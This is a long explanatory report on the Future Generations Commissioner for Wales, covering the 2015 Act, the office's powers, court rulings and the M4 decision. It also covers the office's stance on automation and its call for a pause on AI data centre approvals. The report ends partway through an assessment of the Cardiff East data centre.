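# The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales and Artificial Intelligence

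## What the office is and what the law lets it do

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is an independent official who presses Welsh public services to take account of people not yet born. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created the post. Sophie Howe held it from 2016 to 2023. Derek Walker, who had run the co-operative development agency Cwmpas for twelve years, took over on 1 March 2023. The commissioner's remit covers any long-term question that a Welsh public body's decisions affect. This includes artificial intelligence, although the part of the Act that creates the office does not name any technology.

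### Origins

Wales, one of the four nations of the United Kingdom, has had its own elected assembly (now the Senedd, or Welsh Parliament) and government since 1999, after a referendum on devolution. The Senedd can make laws on any matter the UK Parliament has not reserved to itself.

The Government of Wales Act 1998 gave the new assembly a duty to promote sustainable development, according to the Institution of Environmental Sciences' *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Act*. In 2014 a national conversation called "The Wales We Want" helped to shape a stronger law, according to the advocacy group The Good Lobby (2026). The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a Labour politician who scrutinised the draft in its early stages, recalled that it began as a sustainability bill and was renamed once it emerged that nobody could define the term. He thought "future generations" might prove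 just as vague, and a High Court judge later made a similar point.

According to Law Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Act received Royal Assent, the last step in making a law, on 29 April 2015. Most of it took effect on 1 April 2016.

### The duties on public bodies

The Act sets seven well-being goals for Wales: prosperity, resilience, better health, greater equality, cohesive communities, a vibrant culture with a thriving Welsh language, and global responsibility. It requires every public body on a statutory list to carry out sustainable development, which it defines as improving the country's economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being by working towards those goals. Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?*, describe the inclusion of culture as unusual, because the standard definition of sustainable development covers only the other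 three.

Each body must set its own well-being objectives, designed to maximise its contribution to each of the seven goals. It must publish those objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. With them it publishes a statement explaining why it chose them, what it will do, how it will fund the work each year and when it expects to finish.

The sustainable development principle governs how a body goes about all this: it must seek to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. To apply the principle, a body has to take account of five ways of working:

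- long-term thinking, which means balancing needs now against needs later;
- prevention, or acting before a problem arises or gets worse;
- integration, or checking how its objectives affect the goals and other bodies' objectives;
- collaboration with others who could help;
- involvement of people who reflect the diversity of the area.

"Take account of" is a modest demand. A council can consider the long term with care and still choose the short-term option.

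Each body then reports on its progress and reviews its objectives every year. The Welsh Ministers must also set national indicators (50 at present) with milestones, publish an annual account of progress against them, and issue a Future Trends Report within a year of each Senedd election.

These national measures fit poorly with the public bodies' own objectives. The Auditor General for Wales, who heads the public audit office, pointed out that public bodies do not have to use the national indicators to track their own progress. Some set objectives for more than a decade and others for five years or less. Monitoring well-being objectives is half of Walker's statutory job, but he told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that assessing progress towards them was "impossible" without a common framework (*Fit for the Future?*, 2026).

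The Act covered 55 public bodies in June 2026, according to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing from the Senedd's research service (Minnis, 2026). An extension in 2024 raised the number from 48 to 56, and it fell to 55 in March 2026 when the Centre for Digital Public Services moved back inside the Welsh Government. The bodies include the Welsh Ministers, the 22 councils, the health boards, Natural Resources Wales (the environmental regulator), Transport for Wales and the National Library. Police forces, universities, private companies and UK government departments are not on the list.

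The Act also brings the main local bodies together in Public Services Boards. The council, the health board, the fire authority and Natural Resources Wales must sit on their area's board, and they must invite the police, the probation service, the Welsh Ministers and at least one voluntary organisation to take part. Mergers have left 13 boards for the 22 council areas. Each board assesses the state of well-being in its area and then writes a local well-being plan. It must seek the commissioner's advice on the plan and publish the two together. Boards cannot hold budgets or hire staff, so each plan depends on what the board's members choose to contribute.

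### The commissioner's powers

The Welsh Ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years, after consulting the responsible Senedd committee. They also fund the office, although it monitors them. The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee said this could make the office's independence vulnerable. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office, with £1.6 million a year, was trying to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion.

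Section 18 gives the commissioner a general duty to promote the sustainable development principle, in particular by acting as a "guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs" and by encouraging public bodies to take greater account of long-term effects. For that purpose the commissioner monitors how far bodies are meeting their well-being objectives. Each body sets its own objectives, so a council with unambitious ones can meet them all.

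Most of the powers that follow are advisory. Under section 19 the commissioner may advise or assist any public body, a Public Services Board preparing its plan, or anyone else who wants to contribute to the well-being goals, so the office can advise a company that the Act does not bind. Assistance to a public body cannot include money. The commissioner may also research the goals, the indicators and the principle itself, and may recommend that the Welsh Ministers change the goals or indicators, but must publish any such recommendation. The commissioner can ask for advice from a panel that includes the commissioners for children, older people and the Welsh language, the chief medical officer, and union and business representatives.

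Section 23 also requires the commissioner to publish a Future Generations Report more than a year before polling day in each Senedd election. The report assesses what public bodies should improve in setting and meeting their objectives. Before publishing it, the commissioner must consult every public body, along with representatives of voluntary organisations, businesses, trade unions and the residents of each council area. Commissioners have published two reports, in 2020 and 2025.

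The Auditor General also checks compliance with the Act. The Auditor General must examine each body at least once in every Senedd term to see whether it followed the sustainable development principle when it set its objectives and took steps to meet them. The commissioner monitors whether bodies are meeting their objectives, gives advice, and can choose whether to review a body. Each must take the other's findings into account. Audit Wales officials told the committee that the boundary between the two roles is not always clear, and the two offices manage it through a memorandum of understanding. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, said that nobody starting with a blank sheet of paper would necessarily design the duties this way.

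### A section 20 review from start to finish

The Commissioner's strongest power is the formal review under section 20, in force since 1 February 2016. Howe completed two reviews, and Walker had completed none by June 2026. Howe's review of the Welsh Government, which ran from January 2022 into 2023, shows how the procedure works.

The commissioner opens reviews on their own initiative. By law, a review examines how far a public body protects later generations' ability to meet their needs by weighing the long-term effects of what it does. The commissioner can look at the steps the body has taken or proposes to take, whether it is meeting its objectives, and whether it set them in accordance with the principle. One review may cover several bodies. *Procuring well-being in Wales* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2021), Howe's earlier inquiry, made recommendations to nine. For the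 Welsh Government, she chose to examine the machinery behind policy, which she described on the commissioner's *Section 20 Review* page as often overlooked.

The commissioner then gathers evidence, and may require a body to hand over any information the commissioner considers relevant, unless another law forbids its release. In this case the power to compel mattered little, because the First Minister and the commissioner had both committed to a collaborative approach. Howe's team interviewed ministers, civil servants and other public bodies, and analysed the government's internal processes.

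The commissioner then publishes a report and sends a copy to the Welsh Ministers. In it, the commissioner can make recommendations about the steps a body takes towards its objectives, or about how it should set and pursue them in line with the principle.

Section 22 obliges the body to do what it reasonably can to carry out the commissioner's recommendations, unless the body itself judges that one of two exceptions applies. It may be "satisfied that there is good reason" not to follow the recommendation, either in particular categories of case or at all, or it may decide on an alternative course of action on the same subject.

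Finally, the body publishes its response. If it declines a recommendation, it must give its reasons and say what, if anything, it proposes to do instead. The Act sets no deadline for the response and provides no formal follow-up. The Welsh Government answered Howe with a Continuous Learning and Improvement Plan.

In practice, public bodies don't appear to have to follow the Commissioner's recommendations, because a body that objects need only explain itself in public. Walker told the Senedd committee that bodies must take part, provide evidence and respond, but "they're not required to deliver". The wording of section 22 is somewhat firmer than that, since a body that neither follows a recommendation nor gives a reason is breaking the law. *Meet the Commissioner*, on the Commissioner's website, goes further and describes a duty on public bodies to follow the recommendations.

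Even this qualified duty applies only to recommendations made in a section 20 review. It does not cover ordinary advice or the 50 recommendations in the Future Generations Report of 2025. The Welsh Government could reject the report's recommendation to ring-fence money for prevention without having to meet the tests in section 22.

### What the commissioner cannot do

The commissioner has no veto. According to the office's list of limits, a review cannot overturn a specific decision already made, and the commissioner cannot intervene in planning decisions. The Act also does not provide for fines, or for rulings on complaints from people who think a public body has wronged them.

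Other Welsh commissioners have more power. The Welsh Language Commissioner can impose legally binding penalties on bodies that breach language standards, as Sarah Nason of Bangor University noted in Senedd Research's *Ensuring Fair and Lawful Administration in Wales* (2019). Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, told the Senedd committee that the country's commissioners are regulators, champions of a particular group's rights, or promoters, and she put her own office in the last and weakest category. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, told the same inquiry that not giving individuals legally enforceable rights had been an "intentional policy choice".

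### How the courts have read the Act

That left open whether a resident could go to court anyway. The usual route is judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. A claimant first needs the court's permission to bring the case.

The first attempt to enforce the Act in court concerned Cymer Afan Comprehensive School in the Upper Afan Valley, which Neath Port Talbot council had decided to close. Lawyers for parents argued that the council had breached the Act because the closure could harm the community. In March 2019 Mrs Justice Lambert refused permission for a judicial review. BBC News, in *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, quoted her finding that it was not even arguable that the Act did more than set a "high-level target duty which is deliberately vague, general and aspirational". She said the duty applied to a class of people rather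 than to individuals, so judicial review was the wrong means of enforcing it. She also found the closure "not inconsistent" with the council's published objectives.

The chambers of the council's barristers, 11KBW (2019), described the ruling differently from the BBC. It said the court assumed in the claimant's favour that she could bring such a claim, then found that the council had complied. Both accounts may be accurate if the judge gave two answers to the same claim, but they differ on how much the case settled. The BBC's account implies that individuals cannot enforce the duty at all, while the chambers reported that this claim failed on its facts.

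Rhodri Williams QC, who acted for the campaigners, called the Act "virtually useless" unless individuals could rely on it. Howe took legal advice and stayed out of the case. She did not agree with everything in the ruling, but thought a decision at such an early stage would set no precedent, and her resources were limited.

Later cases have had similar results. Nason reported that by October 2019 three High Court judges in two cases had taken the view that judicial review could not enforce the Act's duties. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, said that year that the Act, as the courts then interpreted it, was "aspirational legislation". Powys County Council's *Llanfihangel Rhydithon C.P. School and Judicial Review* (2022) records that in June 2022 Mrs Justice Steyn refused permission for a challenge to the primary school's closure and rejected an argument based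 on the Act. Campaigners did defeat Neath Port Talbot's plan for a new English-medium "super-school", but on the ground that the council had failed to assess the effect on Welsh-medium schools. The judgment in *R (RhAG) v. Neath Port Talbot CBC* (2022) mentions the well-being goals only as legal background on promoting the Welsh language.

Stokes and Smyth think it would be wrong to dismiss the whole Act on this record, because it imposes different kinds of duty. Judges routinely enforce duties to take listed matters into account, and the five ways of working are such a list. A body that ignored them altogether would be acting unlawfully. The duty to set and publish objectives is even clearer, since a body has either done so or not. The duty to take "all reasonable steps" to meet those objectives is weaker, and a court would normally intervene only if the body had acted irrationally. But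 if a body flagrantly contradicted its own published statement, a judge could assess its conduct against that statement.

This argument is persuasive on the text of the Act, and the case law against it is weak, since the Cymer Afan and Llanfihangel Rhydithon rulings both came at the permission stage. But a win on these grounds would be narrow, because a council told to consider the long term properly could do so and still close the school.

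Environmental groups and a national park authority told the Senedd committee's inquiry that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, and in March 2026 the committee suggested letting the commissioner start such cases. Campaigners challenged the closure of Ysgol Llansteffan, a rural primary school in Carmarthenshire, and lost on every ground. The barristers' chambers 9 Park Place (2026) summarised those grounds as the official code on school closures, a duty under equality law and the council's financial case, and did not list the Act among them.

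## How the powers have been used and what they changed

In 2019 the Welsh Government cancelled a planned motorway around Newport, where the M4 is often congested. Howe had opposed the road. The case is the main test of how far a commissioner can influence a large decision without a veto.

### The M4 relief road

The plan, known as the black route, would have taken the M4 south of the city. Howe objected at the public inquiry in 2017, arguing that ministers had not applied the Act properly. The inquiry's inspector still recommended building the road. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, overruled the inspector on cost and environmental grounds, according to Black's *A U-turn too far* (2026), a councillor's blog post that quotes the news site Nation.Cymru. Drakeford wrote in his decision letter that he gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had. He would have refused the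 road for that reason even if the money had been available.

The cabinet was unwilling to pay for the scheme, for reasons unrelated to Howe, and the cost alone could have stopped it. Her argument concerned the environmental ground for refusing the road. It had failed to persuade the inspector, so any influence she had probably came through the political debate around the decision. She may have made it easier for a first minister with doubts to refuse, but nobody can show that he would have approved the road without her. Howe and other witnesses told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision.

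### Howe's reviews and the 2020 report

Howe's two section 20 reviews are easier to follow up. The Welsh Government responded to the second with an improvement plan, and Walker's office still meets officials to check progress on it. The government was preparing a new version of the plan for 2026 to 2029, according to *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025*, a post on its blog about the Act.

The Senedd committee thought Howe had used her reviews effectively. But the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that reviews take a lot of resources and that it was "unclear whether it has led to any change". Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check.

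Howe's second review examined how ministers and officials make decisions, so the government's budget is a reasonable place to look for effects. Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee (2026) in February that the budget had frustrated both commissioners more than perhaps any other area. Ministers say they apply the five ways of working to it, but he often could not see how they had done so or what decision resulted. He had seen some improvement each year, but not the substantial change he wanted.

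Howe published the first Future Generations Report in 2020, just as Covid arrived. Walker told the committee that the process around the report could not work as the law intended, because "the world was looking in a different direction". Still, in March 2021 the Senedd's Public Accounts Committee drew on the report, and on a parallel one by the Auditor General, in its inquiry into what was holding the Act back. Among other things, it asked for a simpler set of partnerships between public bodies. Five years later the Equality and Social Justice Committee found the position "largely unchanged".

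### Cymru Can and the 50 recommendations

Walker's strategy, Cymru Can ("Wales Can"), runs from 2023 to 2030 and has five missions:

- implementation and impact, meaning better use of the Act itself;
- climate and nature;
- health and well-being;
- culture and the Welsh language;
- a well-being economy.

Food and AI are also areas of focus. Walker told the committee he wanted to tackle the causes of problems instead of launching pilot projects that end after a year. He also told it he wanted to reach finance, personnel and property directors as well as chief executives.

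Walker's team now works with finance directors as they classify each part of their budgets by how far it prevents problems. The office and the government had agreed the framework for this some years earlier, but nobody was using it. One national body found that some of its spending had no preventive effect and decided to review it. One council was considering a target for each department. Walker acknowledged in February 2026 that none of this had yet affected a budget.

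Walker published *The Future Generations Report 2025* in April 2025, a year before the Senedd election, so that parties could use it in their manifestos. Among the recommendations he identified as the most urgent of the report's 50, he asked the government to protect and increase spending on prevention, write a national food resilience plan and introduce a culture bill. He also wanted every public body to plan for accreditation as a Real Living Wage employer, which means paying at least a voluntary rate based on living costs. Only 13 of the 56 bodies then covered by the Act were accredited.

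By July 2026, 50 public bodies (89%) had replied. The Commissioner's *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new government, reports that 22% of recommendations "have been adopted", 30% were accepted and many more were "accepted in principle". The percentages are presumably shares of all the replies, since different bodies gave different answers to the same recommendation.

The response rate is high for non-binding advice, but the percentages are based on what bodies wrote in their replies, and "adopted" does not necessarily mean that a body changed anything. For example, the Welsh Government (2026) marked the recommendation to involve the public more as "adopted", citing a law from 2021, four years before the recommendation, that required councils to publish participation strategies.

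A few results are more concrete. The briefing and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A year of impact powering change*, a summary of the 2025–26 annual report, both give a 38% rise in Real Living Wage accreditation. On a base of 13, that is about five more bodies. Every Public Services Board is now working on a climate risk assessment, up from half before the report. The office's influence is fairly plausible here, because Walker made a specific request and his staff are helping the boards to meet it. Fifteen councils have accepted that they need a food resilience plan, and the office is helping three of them to write one.

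The Welsh Government took longer to settle its reply. Walker told the minister, Jane Hutt, that her first response could have been stronger, and Hutt agreed to reconsider it. In the final version, published on 24 March 2026, Hutt (2026) endorsed 22 of the 23 recommendations addressed to public bodies. She expected the next government to consider many of the recommendations addressed to ministers.

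### What the office's own figures measure

Before Walker took up the post, the Senedd committee asked him for a better way to monitor the office's performance. He now has a three-level framework that tracks Wales's national indicators, how far public bodies carry out the report's recommendations, and the office's own output, such as the quantity and quality of its training. His staff describe it as imperfect and not yet fully established. The second level is the most useful for judging the office, since the economy and the pandemic affect the national indicators far more than a commissioner can.

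The office's output figures are inconsistent. In February 2026 Walker told the committee that his office had given 540 pieces of advice and support in the previous year and 825 in the first three quarters of the current one. The annual report summary gives 492 occasions of "expert advice" for all of 2025–26. Since the full-year figure is lower than the nine-month figure, the two counts must use different definitions. Perhaps the larger one includes lighter forms of support. Until the office publishes one definition and keeps to it, neither count is good evidence that demand has grown.

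The briefing to the new government reports that "86% of people" had a positive impression of the office, but this figure comes from an online survey that ran for under three weeks in autumn 2025 and drew just over 200 responses (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025). According to the survey report, the office and Cavendish Consulting, the firm that ran the survey, sent links to politicians, public bodies and their own contacts, and also posted them on social media. Walker told the committee that the respondents were "key stakeholders" and not the public as a whole. Even among these respondents, a quarter did not have a good awareness of the office's work, and elected politicians and community councils knew less than others.

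The Senedd committee separately heard from nearly 350 members of the public. Most knew little about the Act but liked its aims once someone explained them.

### Money

The office learns its budget one year at a time. The Senedd's public accounts committee had recommended more certainty, but Walker said in February 2026 that nothing had changed. The law allows him to submit an estimate of what he needs, but he said it often reaches ministers after they have drafted their budget, and the office gets the standard 2% rise whatever case it makes. He received no extra money when eight more bodies came under the Act in 2024. He has responded with online courses, training for people who then train others, and Hwb Dyfodol, a network where public servants learn techniques for planning decades ahead.

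The office has also raised £2.9 million from outside sources over nine years, or about £320,000 a year. Much of it comes from sponsors of a leadership academy for young people. Mick Antoniw, by then a member of the committee, asked whether this distracted from the commissioner's main job. Walker said it was "absolutely not a distraction", because the money pays for extra work that fits his duties. He is considering charging organisations not covered by the Act for training.

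Section 20 reviews have become harder to pay for because a change in accounting rules stopped the Commissioner's office from saving reserves for them. The committee called this "unacceptable" because it makes the office more dependent on ministers.

Walker nevertheless planned a review for 2026, but waited until after the May election to choose its subject so that he could first read the new government's programme. He told the committee that he would examine an area of policy, whereas Howe had examined processes. He wanted a subject that mattered to the public and that people already often wrote to him about, and he planned to ask people where to focus before setting the scope. Such a review could attract more attention than one about procurement, but it would be harder to judge because many organisations usually share responsibility for a policy area.

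### The auditor's assessment

Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, published *No Time to Lose*, based on his office's statutory examinations of public bodies, on the same day as Walker's report in April 2025. He found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning and some day-to-day decisions. But some bodies had given it "little or no explicit consideration", and it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He said the health service in particular still needed to make progress. BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reported similar concerns from Walker, who found many Public Services Boards short of resources and support.

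Crompton made four recommendations, and the Welsh Government answered each:

| Auditor General's recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Set out the scope and timetable of an evaluation of the Act | Accepted in principle, but left the decision until after the May 2026 election |
| Reduce uncertainty over funding so that bodies can plan further ahead | Accepted in principle, subject to UK budget timing and election cycles |
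| Find more ways to encourage spending on prevention | Rejected |
| Look afresh at how to measure public bodies' impact | Accepted in principle |

The rejection is the most important of these replies, because both Crompton and Walker had made prevention a central theme. The government said that earmarked money limits how local bodies can spend, and that councils had repeatedly asked for fewer restrictions. It also said that prevention should influence every decision, which makes it hard to separate out in a budget.

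The first reason has some force against Walker, who wanted ring-fenced funding, but it is a weak answer to Crompton. Crompton's proposal included measuring preventive spending better and learning from other countries, and it could have led to less ring-fencing. The committee did not accept the second reason. The finance directors' exercise suggests that bodies can classify at least part of their spending, though it is less certain that they would all classify it the same way.

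### The Senedd's assessment

The Equality and Social Justice Committee gathered evidence from May to December 2025 for *Fit for the Future?*, its report of March 2026. Besides the exercise with the public, it took 59 written submissions and questioned academics, public bodies, both commissioners, the Auditor General and the minister. Its members, who came from four parties, concluded that progress was mixed and implementation too slow. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) quoted the chair, Jenny Rathbone, as saying that public bodies were "still reaching for short-term fixes".

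Much of the evidence concerned the gap between paperwork and practice. Climate Cymru, a campaign network, described "tick-box exercises or greenwashing", and the Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of bodies that use the Act's language while working against it. Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University found that public bodies had made only simple changes, or none, to how they involve people. The Vale of Glamorgan Council complained that its board spends nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing its assessment and plan. Members of the public praised a volunteer network in Torfaen and work by Swansea Council, but saw them as exceptions.

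The government's 2025 report on the well-being goals showed that some environmental measures had improved, certain pay gaps had narrowed and volunteering had risen. But healthy life expectancy had fallen, community cohesion had declined and poverty had persisted. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. These figures are weak evidence against the Act, because Brexit, Covid and the rise in living costs all came after it, and nobody knows how Wales would have done without the Act.

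The committee also could not determine whether the Act offers value for money, though it noted that stakeholders thought the commissioner offered it. Walker's briefing to the new government attributes the phrase "good value for money" to the committee itself, which makes the endorsement sound firmer than it was. Crompton had not assessed the Act's value for money and doubted that anyone could.

Witnesses were almost evenly divided on whether the Act needs stronger enforcement. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental charities, argued that advice had suited the early years but that bodies had since had time to learn their duties. The Welsh NHS Confederation and others feared that tougher rules would turn cooperation into box-ticking compliance. Howe, Crompton and Jane Davidson, a former minister who helped originate the Act, mostly preferred the present approach. But Howe wanted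 formal follow-up of section 20 reviews and the right to go to court when a body fails to comply with one.

Her proposal seems better targeted because it would put force behind findings that a commissioner has already published after an investigation. The committee's suggestion of letting the commissioner start cases is wider, since it covers any decision that conflicts with the Act's principles and goals. Given how judges have treated the Act so far, many such cases might fail unless the Senedd also tightened the duties.

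The committee made eight recommendations in all. It wanted:

- a rapid review of the Act, with draft findings by June 2027 and changes in force before the 2030 election;
- a national conversation about the country's future by the end of 2029;
- simpler partnerships and better-aligned reporting deadlines;
- a study of whether the Senedd should appoint and fund the commissioner in place of ministers, in time for Walker's successor.

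Walker welcomed the report and made requests of his own, including a duty on public bodies to send him their objectives, plans and annual reports. They currently have no obligation to do so, even though his office's job includes monitoring them.

### A new government

Plaid Cymru, which supports Welsh independence, was in government by the summer of 2026, and the M4 motorway soon became an issue again. *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026) reports that on 6 October, ahead of a government announcement on the motorway, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards". He pointed to the summer's extreme heat and wildfires. Later that day, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026) called for the government's transport plans to pass a "future generations test".

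The government ruled out reviving the black route, according to the Nation.Cymru report that Black quotes. Walker wanted this outcome, but an announcement was already due when he spoke, so ministers had probably made up their minds. Labour, which had cancelled the road in 2019, now backed an amended version. Groves (2026), in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*, reported that the party's motion of 21 October called the government's plans to tackle congestion "inadequate". Mansfield (2026), in *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road*, reported transport campaigners' reply that the original financial and environmental objections still stood. The 2019 decision has survived for seven years, but a future government could reverse it.

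Plaid Cymru had also promised to review the Act and to work with the commissioner so that it delivers "meaningful, measurable change". Under the previous government, an academic on secondment had already drawn up options for an evaluation, although Walker told the committee that he would have expected closer involvement. In July 2026 he offered to help ministers with the review and again asked for a national conversation alongside it. He also planned to request a fresh government response to his 50 recommendations by 1 November. The committee's timetable would require ministers to produce draft findings by June 2027, leaving less than three years to change the law before the next election.

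## What the office has said and done about automation and AI

Sophie Howe treated automation mainly as a question about jobs and income. She repeated a forecast that about 35% of UK jobs might disappear, and argued that Wales should prepare by changing what schools teach and by trying a basic income and a shorter working week. Derek Walker's most prominent intervention on AI came on 20 November 2026, when he called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres.

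### Howe on jobs, income and working time

The 35% figure appears to come from a 2014 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University with the consultancy Deloitte. They had developed their method for the United States a year earlier. Machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to estimate the probability of automation for more than 600 other occupations, based on features such as how much dexterity, originality or negotiation each job required. They counted any probability above 70% as high risk.

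They estimated what computers might technically be able to do within a decade or two. They did not estimate whether employers would find automation worth the cost or how many new jobs might appear, so "might disappear" overstates their finding. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues, working for the OECD, looked at the tasks individual workers perform instead of whole occupations, and estimated that only 9% of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk of automation.

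The first of the two decades ended in 2024 without the loss of a third of UK jobs. The forecast is also a poor guide to which jobs AI will affect next, because it was based on a model in which originality was a barrier to automation, and AI systems now write, draw and program.

Howe's policy advice did not depend on the exact figure. With Calvin Jones, she argued for replacing GCSEs, the exams that pupils sit at 16. Her 2020 report covered skills and the future of work, and she later commissioned the think tank Autonomy to examine a basic income and a shorter working week. The UK Parliament controls employment law and most social security, so the Welsh Government could not introduce either policy for everyone, but it could run pilots and change conditions for some public sector staff.

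The Welsh Government ran a basic income pilot for young people leaving local authority care. Those who turned 18 between July 2022 and June 2023 could receive £1,600 a month before tax for two years, without having to look for work. More than 600 took part. The government commissioned a team led by Cardiff University to evaluate the effects.

The pilot provides almost no evidence about automation. The participants had not lost jobs to machines, and most were only starting their working lives. They also knew the money would stop after two years, whereas a basic income meant to replace lost wages would have to continue. The evaluation can show whether a secure income helps care leavers with housing, health or education, which is why they were chosen.

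### Walker and AI in government

Walker's strategy has two focus areas, AI and food, but his office has given more attention to food. By November 2026, the office's website menu listed only food under "Areas of Focus".

In his 2025 report, Walker recommended a dedicated AI team in the Welsh Government. The government later set up an Office for AI, though not necessarily because of his advice. It also created a Strategic AI Advisory Group, on which the commissioner's office has a seat.

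This seat matters for the argument over data centres. In January 2026 a member of the Senedd asked how the government was preparing for the water that AI data centres would use. In the reply, Senedd's *WQ98006* (2026), the minister said the new group would help the government understand AI's environmental effects. So ministers were still seeking advice on the problem while developers were already submitting plans.

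### The growth zones

The UK Government has designated two AI Growth Zones in Wales, where it promises developers easier access to power and planning approval. One is on Anglesey and in Gwynedd, and the other runs along the M4 from Newport to Bridgend. The government expects £10 billion of investment in the southern zone, with at least 5,000 jobs there and 3,400 in the north.

Woodgate (2026), in *Data centres in Wales*, a briefing for the Senedd, notes that these totals mix temporary and longer-term jobs. Data centres need far more people during construction than in operation. One scheme that Cardiff approved in 2024 promised 1,000 construction jobs and 200 permanent ones. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a campaign group, found that most data centres employ only 20 to 50 people permanently. By the government's figures, investment in the southern zone is up to £2 million per job. The industry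 body techUK replies that the main benefit is to the businesses that use the computing. This is reasonable, but those businesses may be outside Wales.

Wales had 154 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity in 2024, the most in Great Britain outside London. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) lists developments of 148, 150, 200, 349 and around 600 MW. Together these come to more than nine times the 2024 capacity, although part of the 148 MW campus is already running.

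Welsh planning policy does not mention data centres, unlike the equivalent policies in England and Scotland. Welsh councils therefore have no national guidance on how much weight to give the need for data centres or how to assess the combined effect of several.

### The call for a pause

Walker asked for a pause on approvals for AI data centres until national guidance and safeguards are in place, and wanted decisions to align with the Act, according to Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (2026). The headline of the office's own announcement, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, is broader than this proposal and could give the impression that he wanted to halt centres already in use. The Welsh-language headline, *Comisiynydd Cenedlaethau’r Dyfodol yn galw am atal pob datblygiad canolfan ddata* (Future Generations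 Commissioner for Wales, 2026), refers to a temporary halt to all new AI data centre developments.

Two weeks later, the countryside charity CPRW backed him. Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, wrote that the pause would cover all new data centres, and that the charity's condition was a full assessment of their collective environmental impact. Whether a pause covers all data centres or only those for AI matters in practice because planning permission is for a building, and an operator could use the same building for AI or for ordinary cloud storage. A pause limited to AI would need a definition of an AI data centre, and Woodgate points out that there is no accepted definition even of a data centre.

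Friends of the Earth's *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* (2026), a petition already online in October, asked the Welsh Government for a moratorium until it had a plan showing why Wales needs data centres and how many it can support within its climate and nature targets. Walker did not start the campaign but added the standing of a public official whose job is to ask about long-term effects.

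The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had already ruled out the idea for the UK Government. In September he said he "won't go as far as a moratorium", according to *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres* (James, 2026). He understood the concerns but thought data centres could be a "magnet" for investment. A week before Walker's call, the Chancellor, John Healey, said he was ready to back more data centres while avoiding a "free-for-all", according to *Healey keen for more UK data centres* (Corbett, 2026).

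Planning is devolved, so Welsh ministers can decide on Walker's pause themselves, despite Burnham's refusal. They can write national planning policy and issue a holding direction, which stops a council from granting permission while ministers consider a case. The planning rules appear to let them issue a direction for a whole class of development as well as for a single scheme, so they may not need a new law to adopt the pause.

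Before the commissioner's call, ministers were more favourable to the industry than he was, but not uncritical. Adam Price, the Plaid Cymru minister for enterprise and energy, told the Senedd that "we don't just want to host hard infrastructure" and that Wales should benefit from it.

A pause would also have less effect than its supporters might hope. The largest scheme on Senedd Research's list, the Vantage campus at Bridgend, already has planning approval, so a pause on approvals would not stop it. Ireland had a moratorium around Dublin from 2021 to 2025, and data centres still used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025. The better argument for a Welsh pause is that ministers could write the missing guidance before deciding the remaining cases. This argument is fairly strong if the pause has an end date. Walker's condition depends on how fast ministers work, so a slow government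 could prolong the pause.

### One data centre and the five ways of working

The best-known of the remaining cases is Cardiff East. Curtis Hall, a Northamptonshire developer, wants to build a data centre on a park and ride site in Llanrumney that serves the city's main hospital, and Cardiff Council wants to sell the company the land. Baxtel's industry directory entry, *Curtis Hall*, describes three buildings and a temporary gas plant of up to 49.9 MW that would run until a grid connection of about 150 MW becomes available in the early 2030s.

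Applied to this scheme, the five ways of working raise quite specific questions.

**Long-term thinking.** A site that drew 150 MW all year would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. According to Woodgate, all the data centres in Wales and south-west England together used 0.37 TWh in 2024, so this one site could use about three and a half times as much. The previous Welsh Government set a target for renewable generation to match all of the country's electricity consumption by 2035, and each new data centre raises the generation needed to meet it. Walker had already warned that Wales was behind. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Letter to Rebecca Evans MS* (2026), sent in February to the minister then responsible for energy, cited advice that renewable capacity must quadruple by 2035 to meet existing targets.

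Wilkinson-Dix (2026), in *Data Centres, SMRs and the challenge for Plaid*, warns that giving data centres priority for grid connections could delay housing, schools and hospitals. On the other hand, a centre that opens in the 2030s may draw on a much cleaner grid than today's, and Welsh firms may by then depend on AI far more than they do now.

**Prevention.** The gas plant is the hardest part of the scheme to defend. At full power it would generate about 0.44 TWh a year. Gas turbines emit very roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the plant would emit about 200,000 tonnes a year, or a million over five years. It could supply only a third of the site's eventual demand. A decision-maker who took prevention seriously could forbid the centre to open before the grid connection is ready, and could require the developer to plan for reusing waste heat, which Woodgate says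 has to be considered from the building stage.

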